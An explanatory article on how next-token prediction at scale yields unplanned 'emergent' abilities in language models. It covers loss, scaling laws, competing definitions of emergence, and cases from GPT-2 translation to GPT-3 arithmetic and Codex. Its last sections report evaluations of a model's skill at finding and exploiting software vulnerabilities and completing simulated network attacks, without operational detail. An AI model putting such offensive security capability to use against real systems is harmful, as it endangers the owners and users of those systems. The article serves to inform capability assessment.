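# Unplanned abilities in language models: how next-token prediction at scale produces them, and whether to cultivate them for research

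## How next-token prediction works and what scale means

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes the probability of each piece of text that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them mainly by having them predict the next piece of text, over and over, across an enormous body of writing. Early models had no other training, yet they could do some arithmetic, translate between languages and write short programs. These are unplanned abilities, meaning that no developer had set them as a training target. Researchers often call them "emergent", a word with several meanings. People disagree about how prediction produces such abilities, whether anyone can foresee them, and what to do about them. Some want to seek out more of them to use in research, while others worry that the next one will be dangerous.

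### One sentence, one token

Models read and predict text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one breaks into several. Developers fix the full list of tokens, called the vocabulary, before training begins. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of six fully open models, five of which have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.

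If each word is one token, a model given the first six words of "She poured the tea into a cup" must predict the seventh. It outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. In an invented but plausible example, "cup" might get 0.50, "mug" 0.20, "pot" 0.05 and "glass" 0.04, with the remaining 0.21 spread thinly over all the other tokens.

The word that actually comes next is "cup". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which here is −ln(0.50), or about 0.69. If the model had given "cup" a probability of 0.90, the loss would have been 0.11. At 0.01, it would have been 4.61. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over 250,624 tokens would have a loss of 12.43 on every token. A lower loss is better, and a loss of zero would mean the model gave the correct token a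 probability of 1.

The loss uses a logarithm because the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and logarithms turn products into sums. Suppose the model gave "into" 0.40, "a" 0.30 and "cup" 0.50. The three together had a probability of 0.06, and their losses are 0.92, 1.20 and 0.69, which average 0.94. Minimizing that average is the same as making the text people wrote as probable as possible, a method statisticians call maximum likelihood. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains it with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. The estimated chance of heads is 17/20 because that value makes the result most probable. Training a language model follows the same logic with billions of adjustable numbers instead of one.

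The loss counts only the token that appears in the text, so a model gets no credit for predicting "mug", even though "mug" would also have been a good ending. Since writers often have several reasonable ways to continue, even an ideal predictor would have some loss.

To write text, the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and feeds the longer text back in.

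### Parameters, data and compute

The model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, start at random values. At each training step, the training program measures the loss on a batch of text and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The largest *K2-Horizon* model's main training stage had 450,000 steps, each on about 34 million tokens, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens. Developers also measure the loss on text kept out of training, because a model could do well on its training text just by memorising it.

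Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the whole run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A handy approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some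 1,600 times the figure for GPT-3.

So "scale" can mean any of three quantities, and they can rank the same models differently. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23.6 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Its 32-billion-parameter sibling uses all of its parameters for every token and trained on more text. By the rule above, the sibling took about twice as much pretraining compute as the model more than ten times its size. A graph of ability against "model size" can therefore look quite different from a graph of the same ability against compute.

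### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow. The best-known early ones come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Where neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

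For a model with 100 million parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.83. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which brings it to 2.68. At a billion parameters, the loss is 2.38. This tenfold increase in parameters raises the probability typically given to the right token from about 6 percent to about 9 percent (these are geometric averages, because the loss is an average of logarithms). The fitted exponent for compute was even smaller, 0.050, so halving the loss by that formula would take about a million times the compute.

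The formula cannot hold forever, because it would eventually take the loss to zero, and text isn't perfectly predictable. Later versions add a minimum loss. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at about 1.69 for their data in their 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla, as van Duijn and colleagues report. The slope can also change from one setting to another, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local empirical fit and not a universal theorem. Losses from models with different vocabularies aren't directly comparable, because loss per token depends on how the vocabulary splits the text.

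Within those limits, the trend is impressively regular. Brown and colleagues extended the compute trend by two orders of magnitude with GPT-3 and saw at most a slight departure from it.

Researchers disagreed early on about how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute for more parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow together, at around 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Many recent developers deliberately go far past 20, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. The K2-Horizon 7B model, for example, was trained on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter.

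A scaling law forecasts a model's average loss over all the tokens in a body of text. Most of those tokens have nothing to do with a particular skill such as adding three-digit numbers. A model could go from failing at such sums to doing them very well while its average loss barely changed, and no one could use the formula to predict the size at which this would happen.

### Pretraining and post-training

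Everything so far describes pretraining, the first and usually largest stage. It produces what researchers call a base model, which continues text. Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, as if the text were a page of exam problems. Developers then train the base model further on instructions, human preferences or tasks with checkable answers, in a stage called post-training.

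Training now involves several stages after pretraining. The largest *K2-Horizon* model first went through "mid-training", which kept the next-token objective but used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, including worked reasoning, code and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. The team then made five copies of the model and trained one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included learning when not to answer). They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checking program scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Finally, the team merged the five copies and trained the result on demonstrations. Other developers follow the same outline. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens, then mid-training, then fine-tuning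 on examples, preference training and reinforcement learning.

The models people use in 2026 have had both kinds of training. If one of them proves a theorem or finds a bug, nobody can credit that to next-token prediction alone, because someone may have trained the model for it directly.

Developers now shape even the base model's abilities more deliberately than they used to. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining text are synthetic, and much of that text was written to teach mathematics, coding and planning. The team also chose the overall data mix that it predicted would give the best benchmark scores. Such a model's ability to solve equations is hardly unplanned, even though its training objective is still to predict the next token.

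The cleanest way to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training is to compare a base model with its post-trained version. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this for models of 4 to 12 billion parameters from several developers. It also tracks the changes stage by stage in the OLMo and Apertus families, whose developers released a copy of the model after each training stage. Few companies release this much, and the most capable models are mostly the least documented. Van Duijn and colleagues list as an open question whether pretraining supplies most of what a model knows and post-training only makes it easier to use.

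### Few-shot prompts, checkpoints and seeds

A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so researchers needed another way to set it a task. In few-shot prompting, the input contains a few worked examples followed by an unfinished one, such as "cheese: fromage, bread: pain, apple:", which the model then continues. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples. The model's parameters do not change. Prompting with an instruction and no examples is called zero-shot.

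The choice of prompt can change a score substantially, and the same prompt can help a large model but hurt a small one. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 got 14.4 percent with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and 41.5 percent with examples (few-shot). On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a fill-in-the-blank format with examples raised the largest model's accuracy by about 10 points and lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. A plot of only the few-shot results would therefore show a much steeper climb with scale than a plot of the zero-shot ones.

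A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. The K2-Horizon team saved one about every 250 steps, mainly so that it could go back to an earlier copy when something went wrong, and released 380 across the six models. Researchers can use them to test the same model at many points in training and see when an ability appeared.

The random seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce different parameters and sometimes different abilities. To check how much depends on luck, researchers have to repeat the run with different seeds. That is easy for a small model, but van Duijn and colleagues put the usual cost of training a large one in the tens of millions of dollars, so most evidence about large models comes from a single run at each size.

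### Scoring an answer

Suppose a model is asked to compute 17 × 24, which is 408. Exact match, the strictest common scoring method, gives 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. An answer of 407 therefore scores 0, the same as an unrelated word.

To score a base model on a multiple-choice question, the tester usually computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation and counts the most probable option as its answer, rather than asking for a letter. Longer options are at a disadvantage because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below 1, so Brown and colleagues mostly compared probability per token. With four options, blind guessing scores 25 percent.

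The third method records the probability the model gave to the correct answer, rather than the answer the model produced. It can also record the logarithm of that probability, which is the loss with its sign reversed. This method requires access to the model's probabilities as well as its text.

Some less strict scores give partial credit for overlapping words. Another, pass@k, is common for programming and mathematics and counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

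These methods can give the same model different scores. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 408, a probability of 0.30 and the wrong answer, 418, a probability of 0.35, and the tester takes the most probable answer. The model scores zero on exact match. On multiple choice, it gets full marks if the options leave out 418 and zero if they include it. A smaller model that gave 408 a probability of only 0.05 would also score zero on exact match, even though the larger model is six times as likely to be right. Some researchers suspect that many apparent jumps in ability appear because the scoring method hides earlier improvements like this one.

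## What "emergent" means

People who call an ability emergent may mean that it was unplanned, that it appeared suddenly, or that nobody could have predicted it. An ability can have any one of these properties without the other two, so evidence about one may be of little use in judging the others.

Mixing up the meanings of "emergent" has already misled people. In 2023 three Stanford researchers, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argued that many jumps in ability come from the choice of scoring method. The US House Science Committee then wrote that this work had "debunked" the best-known paper on emergent abilities, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The Stanford argument was about how sharply and predictably abilities appear. Even if it is entirely right, GPT-3's ability to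 add was still unplanned, because nobody had set out to teach the model addition.

### From physics to language models

AI researchers took the word "emergent" from the study of complex systems, and they often trace the idea to a physicist's essay, *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972). Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but he denied that someone who knew those laws could work out everything else from them.

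One of his examples was the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen slips through the base and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second, so the molecule has no lasting orientation. A heavier molecule of the same shape flips at a tenth of that rate. Sugar, with about 40 atoms, never flips, and all the sugar that living things make twists the same way. The same laws govern all three molecules, but sugar has a stable handedness that ammonia lacks.

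Anderson wrote that "entirely new properties appear" at each level of complexity, and that a crystal "suddenly and unpredictably" shows a new symmetry. His description includes novelty, suddenness and unpredictability, though his argument rests mainly on novelty. His unpredictability also differs from the kind AI researchers discuss. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they did so. They had failed to derive the behavior of a whole from its parts, whereas AI forecasters try to extrapolate from small models to large ones.

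Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at UC Berkeley, brought the essay into discussions of AI. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022), he defined emergence as "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale". Some of his examples are sharp, such as uranium, which starts a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed together. Others are gradual, such as the way people specialise in different jobs as a society grows. He counted both as emergence and reserved the term "phase transition" for the sharp ones. A week later, in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), he described emergent capabilities in terms of developers' plans, as ones "not explicitly designed or intended".

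Most researchers now cite the definition that Wei, Tay and colleagues gave in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Adapting Steinhardt's version, they called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that performance stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above random, and that nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from smaller models. CSET points out that neither addition is in the definition itself. As worded, the definition would also cover a professional basketball player's skills, because the player lacked them at age five, even though they developed gradually.

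The definition also doesn't require an ability to be unplanned. Wei and colleagues list 8-digit addition and instruction following as emergent abilities, although researchers had deliberately trained models to write out the intermediate steps of the addition and to follow instructions. Both count because the training helped only models above a certain size.

Unpredictability doesn't quite follow from Wei and colleagues' definition of "emergent", though they treat it as a consequence. If every small model scores zero on a task, a forecaster can't tell from those scores alone when larger models will score above zero, but might be able to with other measurements of the same small models.

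### What counts as unplanned

"Unplanned" is also ambiguous. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, found at least four meanings of "emergent" in research on language models, one of which was that nobody had explicitly trained the model for the property. They noted that this could mean either that the training text contained nothing relevant to the ability, or that it did and the developers didn't know.

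They knew of no evidence that any language model has an ability of the former kind. To show that one does, researchers would need to connect a model's output to everything in its training text that could have contributed to it, and no method for doing this existed. If emergent abilities are merely ones the developers didn't know about, they remarked, then training is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". For example, ChatGPT could produce plausible-looking (though often illegal) chess moves, and the web is full of records of chess games.

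This is a good objection to the claim that abilities come from nowhere, but not to the weaker claim that no developer had set the ability as a target. Chess can be unplanned in that sense even if the training text contained millions of games. The weaker claim is the one that matters when deciding what to test a new model for, since people tend not to test for abilities they never thought about. Outsiders often can't verify that claim, though, because few companies publish the details of their training.

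### Taking the three senses apart

Suppose a developer trains five models of increasing size on general web text, and their accuracy at converting ounces to grams is 10, 25, 40, 55 and 70 percent. The ability is unplanned because nobody set unit conversion as a target. But the improvement is gradual rather than sharp, and anyone could have guessed the fourth score from the first three.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a real case of this kind. Dong and colleagues examined models' internal activity just before the models began to answer. From that activity alone, they could partly predict how long the answer would be and how many reasoning steps it would contain. They found this planning in models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models were only slightly better. The survey attributes the planning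 to next-token prediction, which does not explicitly require it.

Instruction following is the opposite case, because developers planned it but it appeared suddenly as models grew. They collected many tasks, rewrote them as instructions and trained models on them. Wei and colleagues report that this training made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only when models reached 68 billion. Another team soon got the same ability from smaller models with a different design, so the threshold depended on the particular models and training method rather than on the ability itself.

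An unplanned ability can be predictable even if it appears sharply. Snell and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, took small models that failed at a task and trained them on it directly. They measured how far this shifted the point at which the ability appeared, then used the shift to predict when a larger model would gain the ability without that training. The method works up to about four times the scale of the models tested. If the prediction is correct, the larger model still jumps from chance to competence without training on the task, but researchers know about the jump in advance. The ability would become planned only if the developer responded to the forecast by choosing training data to produce it.

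How suddenly an ability seems to appear also depends on how many models there are to compare. Rogers and Luccioni note that developers commonly released models with around 13 billion, 70 billion, and 150 billion or more parameters. An ability that grew steadily between 13 and 70 billion would look like a jump on a graph with no models between those sizes.

### The stricter demand from complexity science

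Some complexity scientists think all three senses leave out what defines emergence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that a system shows emergence only when a new, simpler description of it becomes possible that still predicts what the system will do. Water is an example. A physicist could in principle track the position and momentum of every molecule, but the equations of fluid flow can predict how water moves from bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass, without the details of individual molecules.

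They give five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- Adding more components produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- The system goes through a rapid change, such as a phase transition, into an organisation that needs a new description.
- The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them.
- It finds a new set of basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities.
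- What it learns on one task lets it solve different ones.

None of this requires a sudden jump, and a jump alone isn't enough to make an ability emergent. A half-written computer program may do nothing until someone adds the last line, but no one would call its sudden success emergent.

Krakauer and colleagues require more evidence for emergence in language models than in water. A whirlpool shows what they call "knowledge-out" emergence, because its complexity comes from interactions among water molecules, which are simple and nearly identical. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts each parameter using text that is already structured. Good performance might therefore just reflect structure that training put there piece by piece, and researchers have to look inside the model to rule that out.

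So a benchmark score can't meet the standard set by Krakauer and colleagues, even if it rises steeply or surprises the developers. They see more promise in claims about internal models of the world, such as the one about OthelloGPT, a small network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues still withhold judgment, because a later study described the mechanism as a large "bag of heuristics" and because the evidence that the network used the representation to choose moves was weak.

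A stronger candidate may be a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, which Berti and colleagues describe. The models had to continue patterns such as ABA using arbitrary words. Early components of the network turned the words into abstract symbols, middle components predicted the next symbol, and later components turned that symbol back into a word. The researchers could use the network's internal activity to tell an A from a B more than 98 percent of the time, even with new words. They found the same three stages in models from three families, but four versions of the older GPT-2 lacked a robust form of the first stage and did badly at the task. This comes close to a simple description that explains an ability. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been investigated this way.

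Some researchers define emergence more broadly. Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that a network's abilities are emergent because they belong to the whole network and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single neurons. That seems true, but it applies to every ability of every neural network, including abilities that developers trained for. Rogers and Luccioni make the same point about a simple program that sorts reviews into positive and negative. Physicists don't agree on a definition either. McKenzie (2025) reviews the concept across the sciences in *Emergence*, defines it by novelty alone, and notes that no one has shown unpredictability or discontinuity to be necessary or sufficient for novelty.

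Krakauer and colleagues' test is useful for finding out how a model does something, but less useful for judging whether the ability is dangerous. A model that could break into hospital computers would be just as dangerous if it used a bag of heuristics to do it.

### Are many abilities really one?

Another objection is that models can do these tasks without having many separate new abilities. Sheng Lu and four colleagues argued this in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2024). In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, as in few-shot prompting. Most of the evidence for emergent abilities came from few-shot prompts, so a model that seemed to gain twenty abilities might have gained only the ability to learn from examples.

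Lu's team tried to separate the effect of examples in the prompt from the effects of instruction training and of prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. They tested 18 models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Berti and colleagues report that without examples, the models did only marginally better than random guessing on all but two tasks. One exception tested recall of Hindu mythology, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words.

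But models trained on instructions can do many tasks without examples, which the argument needs to explain. Three members of the team offered an explanation in a follow-up, *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025). They instruction-trained 90 models, using open base models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and compared the trained models' scores without examples to the base models' scores with examples. The scores were significantly correlated across tasks. They concluded that instruction training doesn't free a model from the limits of its pretraining data, though they don't think models merely recite that data.

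The correlation is weaker evidence than it may look. Both versions of a model share the same pretraining, so anything learned in pretraining would help both, and a hard task would be hard for both. The result fits the idea that instruction training triggers the same process as examples do, but it would also appear if the two worked quite differently.

Better support comes from an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, also described in the survey. They continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on Basque, with or without some English mixed in. Both versions became equally good at predicting Basque text. The version without English lost nearly all its in-context learning within 2,000 steps, and its scores on Basque tests never rose sharply, while the other version's scores rose by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000. In-context learning seems to matter for those tests, but the parameters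 also changed far more in the version without English, so it may have lost other abilities too.

Berti and colleagues reply that newer models have made the findings of Lu's team outdated, citing OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions. This doesn't really answer the argument, because such models have had a lot of post-training.

A few worked sums in a prompt can show a model that it should add, but they can hardly teach it addition, so the model must have had much of the skill already. In-context learning was itself a surprise. Rogers and Luccioni quote an earlier description of it in GPT-3 as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". If Lu's team is right, the list of unplanned abilities gets much shorter but still includes this very general one. A forecaster might then do better to track in-context learning than to study 137 separate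 curves.

The terms below keep the three claims apart.

| Term | Meaning | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned | No developer set the ability as a training target, whether or not the training text contained examples of it | Records of what the developers trained for and how they chose the data |
| Sharp | Performance stays near chance, then rises steeply as scale or training increases | Scores from many model sizes or checkpoints, with the scoring method stated |
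| Unpredictable | Nobody could have forecast the ability's arrival from smaller models | Forecasts made before anyone tested the larger model |

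## Documented abilities that nobody planned

An ability is unplanned if the developers weren't aiming for it, and the best evidence of their aims is usually in their own papers. OpenAI documented the classic cases between 2019 and 2021. GPT-2 could translate a little, and GPT-3 could do arithmetic and write simple programs. Developers now train for all three skills on purpose, so they are no longer unplanned. The most important recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, and Anthropic says it had not explicitly trained the model to do that.

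### Translation in GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the text of about 8 million web pages, or 40 gigabytes. OpenAI collected the pages by following popular links on the discussion site Reddit. The developers were worried about the model's limited capacity, as Brown and colleagues later explained, so they removed pages in languages other than English.

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested whether GPT-2 could translate English into French in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They prompted the model with pairs of sentences in the form "english sentence = french sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. They took the first sentence the model wrote as its translation and scored the results with BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one.

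GPT-2 got a BLEU score of 5 when translating English into French, slightly worse than swapping each word for its French equivalent. It scored 11.5 when translating French into English, which beat several systems built to learn translation without paired sentences, though the best such system scored 33.5. Radford and colleagues thought GPT-2 did better in this direction because it was so good at writing English.

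The translations were poor, but the developers were surprised to get any after filtering out the French pages. To check the filter, they ran a language detector over the training text and found only about 10 megabytes of French, or 0.025 percent of the total. Earlier researchers working on translation without paired sentences had commonly used about 500 times as much French. Some of the remaining French appeared in English pages, next to its translation.

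This is unusually good evidence that an ability was unplanned, because the developers had taken a step that should have prevented it and had measured how well that step worked. They did hope the model would learn a range of tasks, but they did not expect translation to be one of them. They argued that a large enough model would learn to perform the tasks demonstrated in its training text, because doing so would help it predict that text, and they chose varied web pages partly to supply such demonstrations.

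GPT-2's other skills were just as uneven. When Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles, it wrote text resembling summaries, but these scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. It correctly answered only 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions. On questions about a passage it was given, it matched or beat three of four comparison systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 examples of the task.

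Translation soon became a planned ability. OpenAI deliberately kept more non-English text for GPT-3, about 7 percent of the words, and the model scored 39.2 from French into English with 64 examples in the prompt. By 2026 translation was so routine that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and risks, describes the model only as multilingual, with quality that varies by language.

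### Arithmetic in GPT-3

Brown and colleagues wrote ten arithmetic tests for GPT-3, each with 2,000 random problems phrased as questions, such as "What is 48 plus 76?" They scored the answers by exact match. These are the percentages the full 175-billion-parameter model got right:

| Problem | No examples in the prompt | Several examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 76.9 | 100 |
| 2-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 98.9 |
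| 3-digit addition | 34.2 | 80.4 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 94.2 |
| 4-digit addition | 4.0 | 25.5 |
| 4-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 26.8 |
| 5-digit addition | 0.7 | 9.3 |
| 5-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 9.9 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 29.2 |
| Three 1-digit numbers, such as 6 + (4 × 8) | 9.8 | 21.3 |

The digit labels slightly overstate the length of the numbers. Brown and colleagues drew each number in the 3-digit problems at random from 0 to 999, so about 19 percent of those problems included at least one number with fewer than three digits.

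Smaller models did much worse. Even the next largest, with 13 billion parameters, got 2-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time and scored below 10 percent on all other arithmetic, even when given examples. These results made arithmetic a standard example of sharp emergence, although *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that the probability models gave to the right answer improved smoothly with size.

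GPT-3 probably had not memorised most of the sums it got right. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 3-digit problems, written either with a plus or minus sign or in words. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 got about 1,600 of the additions right, so these matches could account for only about 1 percent of its correct additions. The search would have missed a sum laid out in a column or a table, but there are a million possible additions of two numbers below 1,000, and it's hard to believe that the web contains most of them in forms the search missed. The mistakes also looked like errors in calculation. For example, GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, which one would not expect if it were recalling memorised answers.

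The team also reported that it trained GPT-3 on a filtered crawl of the web, pages linked from Reddit, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. None of these sources was designed to teach arithmetic, though all of them contain some numbers. The researchers must have suspected that the model could calculate, since they wrote ten tests of it, but the ability was still unplanned because they hadn't trained the model for it.

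Brown and colleagues also tried puzzles that they thought unlikely to be in the training text, though they couldn't confirm this. In one, they put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked for the original word. GPT-3 solved 8 percent of these with no examples, 45 percent with one example and 67 percent with 100. Nobody had set out to teach it this task, and it seems to have learned it mostly from the prompt. Tokens made the task harder because the model had to work out which letters they contained. When asked to reverse the letters of a word, GPT-3 scored below 1 percent, even with 100 examples.

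Much smaller models can now do simple addition and subtraction almost perfectly. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 98.5 to 100 percent accuracy for four base models, three of which have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Programming, from GPT-3 to Codex

GPT-3 could also write simple Python programs from a docstring, the short description that programmers put at the top of a function. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) call this ability rudimentary but exciting, because OpenAI had not explicitly trained the model to write code. Several of them had also worked on GPT-3, so they were in a position to know how it was trained.

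"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" measures coding ability with 164 programming problems, written by hand so that the answers wouldn't already be on the web. Each problem came with about eight automatic checks on average, and a program had to pass all of them. The paper reports that GPT-3 solved none of the problems, although the version in its main graph had only 12 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the full model's size. GPT-3 had written a few working programs outside this test, which someone could have called an unplanned ability, but anyone who had seen only the test results would have concluded that it couldn't code.

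OpenAI then trained models for this ability on purpose. The team gathered Python files from 54 million public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, filtered them down to 159 gigabytes, and trained GPT models on them for 100 billion tokens. A version of the resulting model, Codex, powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems on its first attempt, and 37.7 percent after further training on correct, self-contained functions.

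Comparing Codex with GPT-J helps show what deliberate training on code achieved. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, solved 11.4 percent of the problems after training on text that was about 8 percent GitHub code. A Codex model with only 300 million parameters, a twentieth of the size, solved 13.2 percent. General training on text that included some code could produce a fair amount of programming ability, but very inefficiently.

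Chen and colleagues also expected Codex to perform better if it started from a trained GPT model. To their surprise, models that started from GPT learned faster but ended up no better than ones trained on code from scratch, possibly because there was so much code to learn from. GPT-3's unplanned ability to program therefore mattered mainly because it suggested to OpenAI that a model trained on code might program well. It contributed little to Codex's skill.

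By 2026, coding was a central goal of training. Anthropic staff with no security training could ask Mythos Preview in the evening to find a serious flaw in a program and by morning have working code that exploited it.

### The security skills of Claude Mythos Preview

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview's predecessor, was good at finding vulnerabilities but almost never managed to write an exploit on its own. In early 2026 it found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, using standard tools and no special instructions, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

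Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, compared Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, and gained partial control of the program another 29 times. The researchers write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

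The 181 successes are less dramatic given how the test was run. The formal version had 250 attempts, according to Anthropic, which would make the success rate about 72 percent. Every attempt began with crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, so Mythos Preview didn't need to discover any itself. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage an attacker can do. Nearly all the successful attempts used the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models when Anthropic removed those two, but across both versions of the test it exploited only four distinct flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. Its improvement over Opus 4.6 was much greater in reliability than in the range of flaws it could exploit.

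In another test, Anthropic gave the models about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and used a five-level scale to grade the worst failure they could cause. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control of the program, on ten targets with all security updates installed.

Memorisation is a concern here too, as it was for GPT-3's sums. When Carlini and colleagues tried the model on known flaws in the operating system Linux, it sometimes referred to published instructions for exploiting them. They therefore concentrated on unreported flaws, which the model could not have read about. It found thousands that it rated as serious, and the oldest one they describe had been in another operating system, OpenBSD, for 27 years. Human experts checked 198 of its reports and gave exactly the same severity rating in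 89 percent of them. This is good evidence that the model could find new flaws, but the methods it used to exploit them were mostly well known, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, so it probably read about those methods in training and learned to combine them.

Outside testers also found a large improvement. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, gave the model security puzzles in which it had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. It succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

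The same attempts look less like a jump when scored by steps completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no human defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

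### How big the jump was

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several security tests and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence and gave separate answers for writing exploits and for finding vulnerabilities.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If the earlier trend had continued, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have arrived around November 2026 instead of April, so it was a substantial jump in a skill that was already improving.

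Part of the dispute arose because people confused two versions of the model. Some testers had used an early copy, which really was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. The AI Security Institute first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulated attack, on an industrial system. Epoch AI reports that the April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no other model had completed it even once. The models also scored near the maximum on several of the tests used to compare them, which hid the difference between them.

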